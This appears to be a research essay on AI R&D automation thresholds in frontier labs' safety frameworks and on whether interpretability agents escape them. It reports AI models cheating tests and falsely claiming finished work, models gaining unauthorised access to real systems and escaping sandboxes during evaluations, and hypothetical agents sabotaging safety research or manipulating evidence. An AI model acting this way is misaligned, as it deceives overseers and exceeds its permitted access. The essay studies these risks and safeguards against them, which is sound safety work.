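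METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. This judgement draws on all the evidence. The statistical estimate from the AECI alone is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The slope depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, they matter because they continue the steeper line after Claude Mythos. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise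 as fast as before.

The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks the jump accounts for much of the result. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to give a one-off gain, and that allowing for this reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. METR's variations on the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says nearly all were around 2. METR also got 1.4 when it added models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean some of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

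METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls that estimate substantially uncertain. For now, researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. One told METR that people discover promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what works. The acceleration also started around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but something else that autumn could have contributed, and METR thinks non-AI factors probably did at first.

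METR lists several ways the estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

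Outsiders can check only a small part of this. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Rodriguez, replies to Ord that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. This is a fair reply, but it means that critics cannot examine the strongest evidence for the conclusion. METR acknowledges that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

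According to the list Mowshowitz quotes, the data METR received included figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute and benchmark scores, along with forecasts for a future model and staff interviews. Nearly all of this concerns building stronger models, so the study provides good evidence about whether AI speeds up capabilities research but very little about whether it speeds up interpretability.

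### Whether Anthropic had crossed its line

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

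In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again assessed the risk from automated research as low. It reported that the model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with the existing trend. METR's outside tests were consistent with this.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the November study as her colleagues' work, went further than the study. Mowshowitz quotes her view that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the dramatic acceleration threshold "has already been crossed".

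The figures METR published don't settle the matter, because Anthropic's rate test does not simply compare this year with an earlier one. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Suppose that progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the actual pace is

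2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times the pace without AI. On this way of dividing the credit, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to pass, which is within METR's range but near the top of it. If METR's baseline was unusually slow, the test's other comparison, with the fastest pace before AI contributed much, gives less than 2 as well.

A good reply on Cotra's side is that the non-AI causes may have given a one-off boost that would have faded by now. Anthropic wrote in August that factors other than AI probably caused the speed-up in 2025, but that its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If progress without AI would have fallen back to its old pace, the relevant figure is 2 again. Which of the two is right depends on what would have happened in a company without AI, which benchmark scores cannot show.

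Anthropic's first response came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he shares many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the evidence is commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

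On 10 November, before that report appeared, Anthropic told investors that, based on its forecasts, it had met the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. An earlier version of the investor filing had stated that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found that the new version omitted this statement.

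These positions are compatible if the rate test applies to the company and the substitution test to a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, however, thinks readers of the system card are being "gaslit" about automated research. Their compatibility does depend on evidence that nobody outside the company can examine, since METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating, among other things, forecasts for future models.

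Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has since postponed the pre-training of its next leading model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety and said no incident had prompted it. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. If they use AI agents to do much more safety research, Anthropic's poll results and share of AI-led work could rise while the slope of the capability index falls.

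### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI made a different kind of judgment in the same month, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI released outside the company. The High rating depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, so OpenAI can apply it to one model without first deciding how fast the whole company is progressing. Help to safety researchers counts, because the threshold covers every researcher.

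OpenAI's release safeguards also had to address the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, so they do not show what a High rating for self-improvement alone would require.

### Two hypothetical agents

Two hypothetical agents make the clauses easier to compare. The specialist completes month-long interpretability projects as well as an entry-level researcher would, at a similar cost, but is weak at large-scale training. The generalist is equally good at interpretability and can also do entry-level work in every other branch of AI research. The table gives a verdict on each agent under the thresholds described earlier.

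| Threshold | Specialist | Generalist | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI R&D-4 (withdrawn) | Arguably crosses | Crosses | Whether one entry-level job is enough |
| Anthropic's AI R&D-5 (withdrawn) | No, unless its findings speed up scaling | Only with a dramatic effect | Acceleration of effective scaling |
| Anthropic's substitution test | No | No | "All" research staff |
| Anthropic's rate test | No, unless its findings speed up capabilities | Possible, but unlikely alone | Doubled progress in capabilities |
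| OpenAI's High | No | Close | Every researcher, and mid-career skill |
| OpenAI's Critical | No | No | Superhuman skill, or a fivefold pace |
| Google DeepMind's acceleration level | No, unless its findings speed up capabilities | Possible | Substantially faster AI progress |
| Google DeepMind's automation level | No | No | A whole team working on capabilities |

AI R&D-4 is the only threshold that the specialist plausibly crosses, but its wording is ambiguous. It referred to the work of "an" entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A junior member of the interpretability team is such a researcher, so on a plain reading an agent that can do all of that person's job qualifies. But in its change log Anthropic described the same threshold as the ability to fully automate "entry-level AI research work". That seems to cover every junior research job, including those on the pre-training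 team, which the specialist can't do.

The word "fully" also matters, because a junior researcher may do more than complete month-long projects. If the researcher also helps colleagues with urgent problems and keeps track of several projects over a year, an agent that is good only at separate projects has not fully automated the job. If the agent did qualify, Anthropic would have had to protect it against theft and write an affirmative case about its goals, even if the agent had never worked on a training run for a stronger model.

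An agent that specializes in interpretability would clearly fall short of Anthropic's present substitution test. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers and engineers, and 20 of them were junior interpretability researchers, the agent could replace only 2% of the staff. Its low cost makes no difference, because Anthropic's limit of five times the cost of the employees applies to AI that can do all of their work.

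The rate test is the one that the specialist's findings could affect. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year. Suppose that the agent's discoveries raise the algorithmic factor from 3 to 3.3. The year's scale-up is then 3 × 3.3 = 9.9 instead of 9, and the overall pace is

log 9.9 / log 9 ≈ 1.04

times the baseline, or 4% faster. A 10% improvement in a year's algorithmic gains would be a remarkable result for one interpretability programme, judging by what the field has contributed to capabilities so far. It would still be nowhere near double.

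The specialist could also speed up progress indirectly. If it took over the interpretability team's routine work, the company could move people from that team to pre-training, and stronger models might arrive sooner. Anthropic requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so it would have to decide whether the cause was automation or the additional staff working on capabilities. With a team of 20, the effect would be small either way.

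The generalist crosses AI R&D-4 on either reading because it can do any entry-level research job. Unlike the specialist, it has a wide enough range for the current substitution test, but it fails because it can't do the work of senior researchers.

It may also have less effect on the rate test than one would expect. Say that entry-level work is 30% of all the research work at a company, and that people must still do the other 70% at their usual speed. Even if the agents did their part instantly and for nothing, research output could rise to at most

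1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43

times its old level. Under the square-root rule, the overall pace would rise by a factor of about 1.1. The limit isn't strict, since thousands of cheap agents could take on junior projects that the company had never had the staff for, and might find a few large improvements that way. Agents used for capabilities research could also make their successors more skilled, which is the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to catch.

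A small change in skill would matter most at OpenAI's High threshold. The generalist could assist every researcher, so it meets the breadth requirement, which the specialist fails. It falls short because it works only at entry level and OpenAI's standard is a highly capable mid-career engineer, but a somewhat better version would cross the threshold.

If the generalist improved until it could do the work of any researcher at the company, at every level and at an acceptable cost, it would meet Anthropic's substitution test and reach Google DeepMind's automation level. This would be true even if its owner used it only to study features and circuits, because these thresholds depend on what a model could do. It would not meet the rate tests until its work or findings made capabilities improve faster, so for those tests the purpose of the work matters here through its effect on progress.

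Premise 3 therefore fails for a specialist interpretability agent under every threshold now in force at the three companies, but it holds for a generalist that is skilled enough. Whether an agent is a specialist or a generalist depends on how well its interpretability skills carry over to capabilities research. A developer shouldn't assume that its agent is a specialist just because it has only ever done interpretability. The developer would have to test the agent on capabilities projects and check that it was not holding back.

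Anthropic has declared its rate test met, but that would not make a specialist interpretability agent working there a model that crosses the threshold. Mythos 5.2 is not one either. But Anthropic plans to log and search all critical AI development work across the company, so if it counts interpretability as critical, it would monitor the agent because of an acceleration to which the agent had contributed nothing.

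## Whether a safety purpose removes the danger

A capability threshold only indicates danger, so a model that crosses one might still do no harm in the job its developer gives it. Premise 4, that a safety purpose changes nothing, is therefore partly a claim about harm, and whether it is true depends on how the harm would happen.

Clymer and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 20 participants, distinguish the risks of handing research over to AI from the risks of faster progress. Once agents do most of the research, a rogue employee or an agent with the wrong goals can do damage that nobody notices. Faster progress can leave governments and safety teams behind, and it makes a stolen model more dangerous. There are thus four routes to harm: progress gets ahead of oversight, someone steals the model, an insider uses it for other work, or the model sabotages the research. This section considers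 each route on the assumption that the agent is good enough to cross the thresholds and that its developer uses it only for interpretability.

### Progress outruns oversight

Safety tests, laws and security upgrades all take time. If models improve much faster than before, a developer may have a dangerous one before anyone has worked out how to contain it. In a rough research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) sets the danger level at the point where AI makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A company that used to halve the computing power it needed for a given level of ability every twelve months would then halve it every four, an eightfold reduction in one year, on top of any gains from new chips.

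Davidson worries most about progress that needs no new chips, because waiting for chips currently slows a developer down, and its rivals can estimate roughly how many it has. If better software alone produced rapid gains, a developer could no longer rule out that a competitor was advancing quickly, and might take less care in order to keep up.

An agent that spends its time explaining features does none of this unless its findings also improve models. Purpose matters a great deal on this route because the harm depends on where the research effort goes. The same agent could shorten the time available for safety work or make better use of it.

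### The case for putting AI labour into safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), makes the most developed argument for the second use. He describes a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, and a competing one in which AI that people can use safely helps them handle the next level of capability. He calls the levels of capability that a developer could handle safely its "safety range", and the danger is that the first loop pushes the developer's models outside this range.

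Carlsmith, like Anthropic, expects safety research to fall behind if it stays at human speed, unless the problem is easy or developers slow down for a long time. He wants developers to be able to slow down, but doubts that a pause of many years is achievable. That leaves AI labour as the obvious way for safety research to keep up. Refusing to use it would slow safety research without slowing capabilities research.

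Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety research but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions around it. He suggests that this may be the best time to pause if developers can only manage a limited pause. An earlier pause would mostly give human researchers more time, and a later one would mean working with AI that might be able to take over. He admits that this argument is not conclusive. Developers who keep advancing towards dangerous capabilities and promise to stop at the last moment give people good reason to doubt them, and practice at slowing down early might make it easier to do so later.

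Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence could do that research too. It might be much easier to build, and whoever had it could use it on the rest of the alignment problem. He thinks interpretability is a promising use for such AI labour, because a huge amount of expert-level work on models' internals could show how far to trust AI on tasks where people cannot judge the output directly.

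### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show why it matters which research the agents do. Suppose that, at today's pace of research, a company would take six years to build models it could not control with present methods, and its safety researchers would take nine years to develop methods that would work on those models.

| Use of agents | Uncontrollable models possible after | Safety methods ready after |
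|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 9 years |
| Both kinds of research go three times as fast | 2 years | 3 years |
| Only safety research goes three times as fast | 6 years | 3 years |

If agents triple the speed of both safety and capabilities research, the company's models still get just as far beyond what it can control. The period without adequate safety methods shrinks from three years to one, but models improve three times as fast during that year. Anything that agents cannot speed up, such as passing a law, has to happen in two years instead of six. If the company uses its agents only for safety research, the methods are ready three years before it needs them.

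The order depends on a ratio. If agents make safety research s times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast, the safety methods come first when

9 / s < 6 / c, or s / c > 1.5.

If s is 3, safety research stays ahead as long as c is below 2, so the company can tolerate some carry-over from interpretability to capabilities. If the agents' findings made capabilities research 1.5 times as fast, uncontrollable models would be possible after four years, a year after the safety methods were ready. Measured gains from interpretability have so far been much smaller than this speedup.

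This example includes only one company. If a rival used its own agents to triple capabilities research from the same starting point, uncontrollable models would be possible after two years whatever the first company did. The example also treats the two kinds of research as separate. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader doubted that most interventions affect only what AI can do or only what people can handle safely, and Carlsmith agreed that the two are not independent. He also notes that a company that holds back capabilities gives up the better research agents that new models would provide, so its safety research might not stay at three times the old pace.

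Even so, the example gives a developer reason to care about the balance between alignment and capabilities research once AI is speeding up research this much. Davidson suggests that the developer use more than twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment as on improving capabilities, not counting training or serving customers. He is least sure about this measure, partly because it may be hard to tell alignment work from other work.

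### Someone steals the model

A thief who copies a model's parameters also gets its abilities. If a model that explains features can also improve training methods, the thief can use it for that, even if its owner decided to use it only for interpretability.

Stealing a capable research agent could be worse than stealing an ordinary model. Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves could use the agent to build more powerful systems without first assembling a team of skilled researchers. The stolen system might seem manageable at first but become extremely dangerous after months or years of improvement. Davidson adds that theft by a state could make it very hard to agree on a worldwide pause if one became necessary.

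Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI can also strengthen defences and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. They still favour caution about systems that could rapidly improve until they could cause a catastrophe, at least until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

Interpretability research may even increase what an intruder could steal. An agent needs access to a model's internals to examine its computations, so an intruder who took over the agent's workspace might also reach the models it was studying. An agent with a narrow range of skills would be worth less to a thief, but its owner's reasons for using it would not affect its value.

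### An insider turns it to other work

A safety purpose reduces the danger from insiders only if something enforces it. Suppose a company tells its staff to use an agent only for interpretability, but runs the agent on its ordinary research cluster. An employee who can write the agent's instructions could ask it to improve a training method instead. The policy would change how most staff used the agent, but it wouldn't prevent any of them from using it for other research.

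Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover a developer's own staff. The company notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than customer products, and that someone might modify a model without permission. Its suggested remedies include a usage policy for staff, and controls or monitoring strong enough to stop people from getting around the policy.

Davidson fears that a company's leaders could gain illegitimate power through close control of an AI workforce that outproduced millions of human experts. Restricting that workforce to interpretability would protect the public against a junior employee, but not against leaders who could lift the restriction whenever they liked. This is one reason he wants a responsible outside organisation to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

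Misuse might also look like legitimate work. Interpretability projects can involve training networks and fine-tuning models, as OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment did, so a developer cannot tell what a training run was for just from a log showing that it happened. The run's size is easier to notice. Clymer and colleagues want developers to be able to detect unauthorised training runs and unexplained uses of large amounts of computing power. Such monitoring would catch an insider who diverted thousands of chips, but perhaps not one who tested a new architecture on a small model.

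### The model sabotages the research

A safety purpose can increase the danger when the agent doing the research has the wrong goals. If such an agent works on capabilities and quietly does bad work, the next model will probably score lower than expected, and its developer will want to know why. An agent working on interpretability could wrongly report that the next model has no hidden goals without lowering any score, and the developer may release the model because of the report.

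A related worry is that an AI that wanted power would have more reason to undermine safety research than capabilities research, because successful safety research would get in its way. Carlsmith calls this "differential sabotage". The harm would also spread to later agents if each generation helped to assess the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes such a plan, in which each agent supplies evidence that its successor is safe. The plan depends on the first agent not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

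Anthropic gives a similar warning in its recommendations for the automated R&D threshold. It thinks that by then AI might be doing much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and might also be very good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. It therefore wants developers to carefully consider the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI has manipulated it.

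An agent restricted to interpretability can only examine finished models, so it has fewer ways to tamper with the training of its successors than one that prepares their data or writes their training code. Whether this advantage outweighs the influence the agent has through its conclusions depends on how much people rely on them. A hostile agent has little influence if it only lists features for human researchers to examine further, but a great deal if it gives a verdict and nobody checks the work behind it.

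### The case that such AI is already too dangerous

Some critics think that no assignment would make AI of this kind safe. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets out the reasoning. Solving alignment seems to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, towards which human scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years. An AI that could solve it would be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive, and people would be unable to tell whether its solution was correct, mistaken or a trap.

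The supplement also describes what might happen when developers do notice a flaw in the AI's plan. They could keep asking for new plans until they get one that still has flaws but is too complicated for them to find any.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that there is no "sweet spot", because AI able to improve safety radically could already overpower people despite their precautions. He reports that as of early 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should find ways to become smarter before attempting technical alignment. This would probably require a long pause in AI development.

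The disagreement is largely about how capable an AI has to be to be useful. The supplement's argument is about AI that solves alignment, but an interpretability agent could be useful long before it could do that. An agent with a competent researcher's skill and the ability to sustain repetitive work could help check a million features for signs of deception, without having to understand intelligence better than anyone alive. The critics can reply that such an agent's work would not be enough to make a superintelligence safe, and they might be right.

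Carlsmith argues that even if alignment turns out to be too hard for automated research to solve, the research could help produce evidence of that, which might persuade people to stop. The If Anyone Builds It supplement is sceptical of this too. It predicts that companies would treat a model's own warnings about betrayal as a fault in its training data and train the model to stop giving them.

The forum post *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that AI companies are taking a gamble, because they do not know how difficult alignment is, expect it to be too difficult for them, and plan to solve it with a method that nobody has ever used. Carlsmith partly answers complaints that AI would be doing people's "alignment homework" by pointing out that hardly anybody objects to AI doing capabilities homework or cancer research, so delegation alone cannot be the problem. But a failed cancer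 study does not usually put everyone at risk, so his answer does not remove the worry about an untested method.

A more practical objection is that AI may speed up capabilities research before safety research. According to *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, capabilities research is easier to verify and has progressed rapidly, while practical progress on interpretability has been slow. In a hypothetical example, agents make capabilities research three times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, so uncontrollable models become possible after two years but the safety methods take six. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concludes that the developers least concerned about risk will push ahead regardless, and that society needs norms or laws to slow them down.

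This is a strong objection to using agents for everything and hoping that safety benefits as much as capabilities, but a weaker one to using them only for safety research, since even a small speed-up there helps if capabilities research goes no faster. However, a developer would have to accept the commercial cost, and so would its rivals.

### Can people check the work?

The usual reply to the critics is that people can judge research without being able to produce it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. If so, people could use an agent that was better than them at interpretability and still reject its bad work.

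Checking work is often easier than producing it, but not always. Someone at the talk pointed out that it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. The difficulty of checking research also depends on how good the check has to be. A reviewer who can spot a terrible paper may be unable to tell a sound one from one with a subtle mistake.

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. At one extreme, researchers only need to see whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. At the other is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. What he calls normal science falls between the two: people interpret experiments and test the interpretations with further experiments. He puts much of alignment research in this group and is fairly optimistic about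 automating it, because people have judged this kind of work well in physics and biology.

Much of interpretability belongs in the middle group too, since people can test many of its claims by intervening on the model. It is much harder to check a claim that a model has no hidden goal, which is the kind of claim a developer most wants to be able to make before releasing a model. The agent may have found nothing because the model has no such goal, because it looked in the wrong place, or because its method cannot detect such goals. No single experiment can distinguish between these possibilities.

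Even honest agents could get such claims wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons why reviewers might miss their errors. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some will be unlike human mistakes, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Reviewers may also have to hurry, because agents produce so much more work than people do.

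The paper cites evidence that models already misreport their work under pressure. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Tasks with no honest solution are an extreme case, and developers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible. An interpretability agent looking for a hidden goal may face a similarly impossible task without anyone knowing.

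Many correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion if they share a weakness. To take another invented example, suppose that a model is as likely as not to have a hidden goal, and that an agent runs ten studies to look for it. If the model has no such goal, every study will come out clean. If it does have one, each study has a 50% chance of missing it. When the studies are independent, ten clean results reduce the probability of a hidden goal to

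1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) = 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies use the same technique, and that there is a 10% chance that the technique cannot detect this kind of goal at all. The ten clean results then leave a probability of about 9% that the model has such a goal, roughly ninety times as high as before. A hundred more clean studies with the same technique would hardly reduce that probability. A shared technique is easy to notice, but agents built from the same model may also share blind spots that nobody knows about.

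In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but a developer might release a powerful model because of one and discover the error only afterwards. Some of the evidence may also stop being valid after the research is finished. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, but the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

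Carlsmith proposes starting with work that people can check and using it to get better at checking the rest. Agents could run many experiments on different ways of supervising AI, or look for signs of scheming in models that researchers had deliberately trained to scheme. He would even consider using agents suspected of scheming for work that people could verify thoroughly, though he thinks people should first look for another plan and that any such use should be temporary. This gives interpretability agents a sensible place to begin, but it does not yet give people a way to trust the agents' reports that a model is safe.

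### Two meanings of "dangerous"

People who disagree about whether a safety purpose removes the danger may be using the word "dangerous" differently. It can mean that something requires safeguards, or that nobody should use it. Hospitals use radioactive material every day and treat it as dangerous in the first sense, since it is just as radioactive when the purpose is to treat cancer.

Safety frameworks mostly use the first sense. Anthropic responds to its automated R&D threshold with safeguards, and even OpenAI's halt at Critical lasts only until the company has specified suitable ones. Davidson would have developers pause at early signs of danger but let them continue with adequate protection. The argument about interpretability agents can therefore show at most that a capable agent needs the safeguards that go with a threshold. Showing that developers must not use the agent would take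 a further argument, which the If Anyone Builds It supplement tries to provide.

A safety purpose can remove a reason not to use the agent, because research that helps people control AI doesn't necessarily let progress outrun oversight. But it does very little to remove the reasons for safeguards. The developer still has to protect the model from theft, prevent insiders from redirecting it and check whether its results are honest. Checking for honesty is more important when the results are about safety.

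The second sense can also apply to one job and not another. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. A developer could follow this advice and still have an agent search a model for suspicious features, as long as people tested what it found and did not treat a search that found nothing as proof that the model was safe.

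## What form an exception for safety research could take

None of the three companies' frameworks treats interpretability differently from other AI research. A developer could write a rule that does, but people who want an exception for safety research may have very different rules in mind. There are at least four:

1. Leaving it out. Safety research doesn't count when the developer judges whether a threshold has been crossed.
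2. Lighter safeguards. The crossing counts, but the model needs less protection while it is doing safety research.
3. Reserved labour. The model gets every safeguard that the threshold calls for, and the developer uses its research labour for safety.
4. Restricted systems. The developer may run research agents only inside a system that allows interpretability work and little else.

Whatever rule a developer chose should fit the reason for the threshold. Someone would also have to check that work called safety research really is safety research, because any advantage attached to the label would give people a reason to apply it to other work.

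### Leaving safety work out of the count

This rule makes little sense for a substitution test. If a company had a model that could replace its entire research staff but used it only to explain features, it could report that it had crossed no threshold. It would then not have to give the model special protection against theft, even though a stolen copy could still do the whole staff's work.

For a rate test, the rule is either unnecessary or harmful. Interpretability findings that never improve a model have no effect on the pace of progress, so there is nothing to leave out. If the findings do speed up progress, the speed-up is as dangerous as one from the pre-training team. The developer would also have to work out how much of the speed-up to subtract, and METR could only guess at AI's overall share of the acceleration at Anthropic.

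A milder version would leave safety projects out of a statistic, such as the share of research projects that AI agents lead. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and agents lead 10 of the safety projects and 20 of the others. Agents lead 30% of all projects, but 25% (20 of 80) when safety projects are excluded. If the company renames ten of the agent-led capabilities projects "model understanding" and counts them as safety, the share drops to about 14% (10 of 70), even though the agents are doing the same work.

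Google DeepMind's automation level refers only to teams that work on capabilities. Google is only choosing which human jobs to compare a model with, so this is not the same exception, although it may look like it.

### Lighter safeguards and the precedent of trusted access

A safety purpose makes few, if any, safeguards unnecessary. Using a model for safety research does not prevent theft, and it makes sabotage by the model more worrying because people will rely on the results. If only ten employees can use the agent, a developer might drop the filters that block strangers' requests for help with weapons. But the reason for dropping them is the limited access, which would apply equally if the ten employees worked on pre-training.

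Developers already relax safeguards for some users in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic blocks dangerous requests about biological weapons with classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, and gives trusted users exemptions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give a small group of testers access to the first Astra model for advanced cybersecurity work, and then to expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A defender who wants to fix a security flaw may have to show that it can be exploited, and an attacker would ask for the same thing in the same words, so the requester's identity is often the best evidence of how the answer will be used.

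Interpretability researchers could get similar access. But vetting protects against malicious people, and here the model does the research. OpenAI lists unauthorised actions by the model as a separate danger that exists even when no user means harm.

That danger became real in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities, and someone had left internet access open by mistake. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The evaluators were trusted and the purpose was safety. Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis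 is that the models in the first three incidents may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow task.

Anthropic kept the exemption for evaluators but asked them to add protections. Evaluators should normally run cyber evaluations in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. Before the evaluation, they should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision. They should also check beforehand that the task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. They should tell the model what it must not touch and monitor it in real time.

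The evaluators also needed their exemption because nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a classifier is blocking the hacking. An interpretability agent would need a similar exemption only in a few cases. For example, a developer might normally keep agents away from the parameters of its best models, but an interpretability agent needs some access to a model's internals. That would justify an exemption from this one restriction, with extra monitoring to compensate, but not weaker protection in general.

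Some safety research needs more protection than ordinary work. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 reinforcement learning environments (scored tasks) in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making bioweapons. The experiment was useful because it indicated that cheating in training can lead to much worse behaviour, but it would have been reckless to use lighter safeguards just because it was safety research.

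Lighter safeguards for safety research would also encourage mislabeling. An employee in a hurry could label a job as safety research to avoid a slow review. If agents write their own job descriptions, they could do the same, and an agent with the wrong goals would have a strong reason to choose the label that brings less monitoring. A separate person or system would have to assign the label and later check that the job matched it.

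### Reserving a model's labour for safety

A rule that reserves the model's labour for safety fits the thresholds much better. It keeps the protections against theft and sabotage, and it targets the danger that a safety purpose can reduce, which is progress getting ahead of oversight.

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP thinks "pace" is too vague and suggests a more precise meaning. Under its proposal, experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and at what level. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move computing power and staff from those activities to other work. This could be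 research that makes further automation safer, including research that makes society more resilient, or diffusion, which means getting existing AI into wider use.

Because diffusion counts, a company could follow the plan by serving more customers, without doing any extra interpretability research. IFP also accepts that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The plan is therefore less strict than a rule that reserves a model for safety. It is probably also easier for companies to accept, because they could keep earning money from their models.

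IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to draw up guidelines in advance, with input from AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators such as METR. The guidelines would cover risk thresholds, required human oversight, and how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. IFP does not claim that anyone should apply them yet, and it leaves open how large the incentives should be. Without strong incentives, a company that was ahead would have little reason to move its best agents to other work.

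Davidson's proposal to use more than twice as much computing power for alignment as for capabilities sets a definite ratio, but a company could meet it by relabelling its research. A company that uses 60 units of internal computing power to run AI on capabilities research and 40 on alignment could relabel 27 of the 60 as alignment, making the split 67 to 33, just over two to one. The ratio also doesn't limit the total, so the company could double both figures and still comply while putting twice as much AI labour into capabilities.

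Davidson would let the company drop the ratio if there were a consensus that it had solved alignment in a way that would keep working for ever stronger models, or if it risked falling behind a less cautious competitor that spent a smaller share on alignment. He suggests that it might be better to insist on a high standard of alignment instead, which would avoid having to sort the work.

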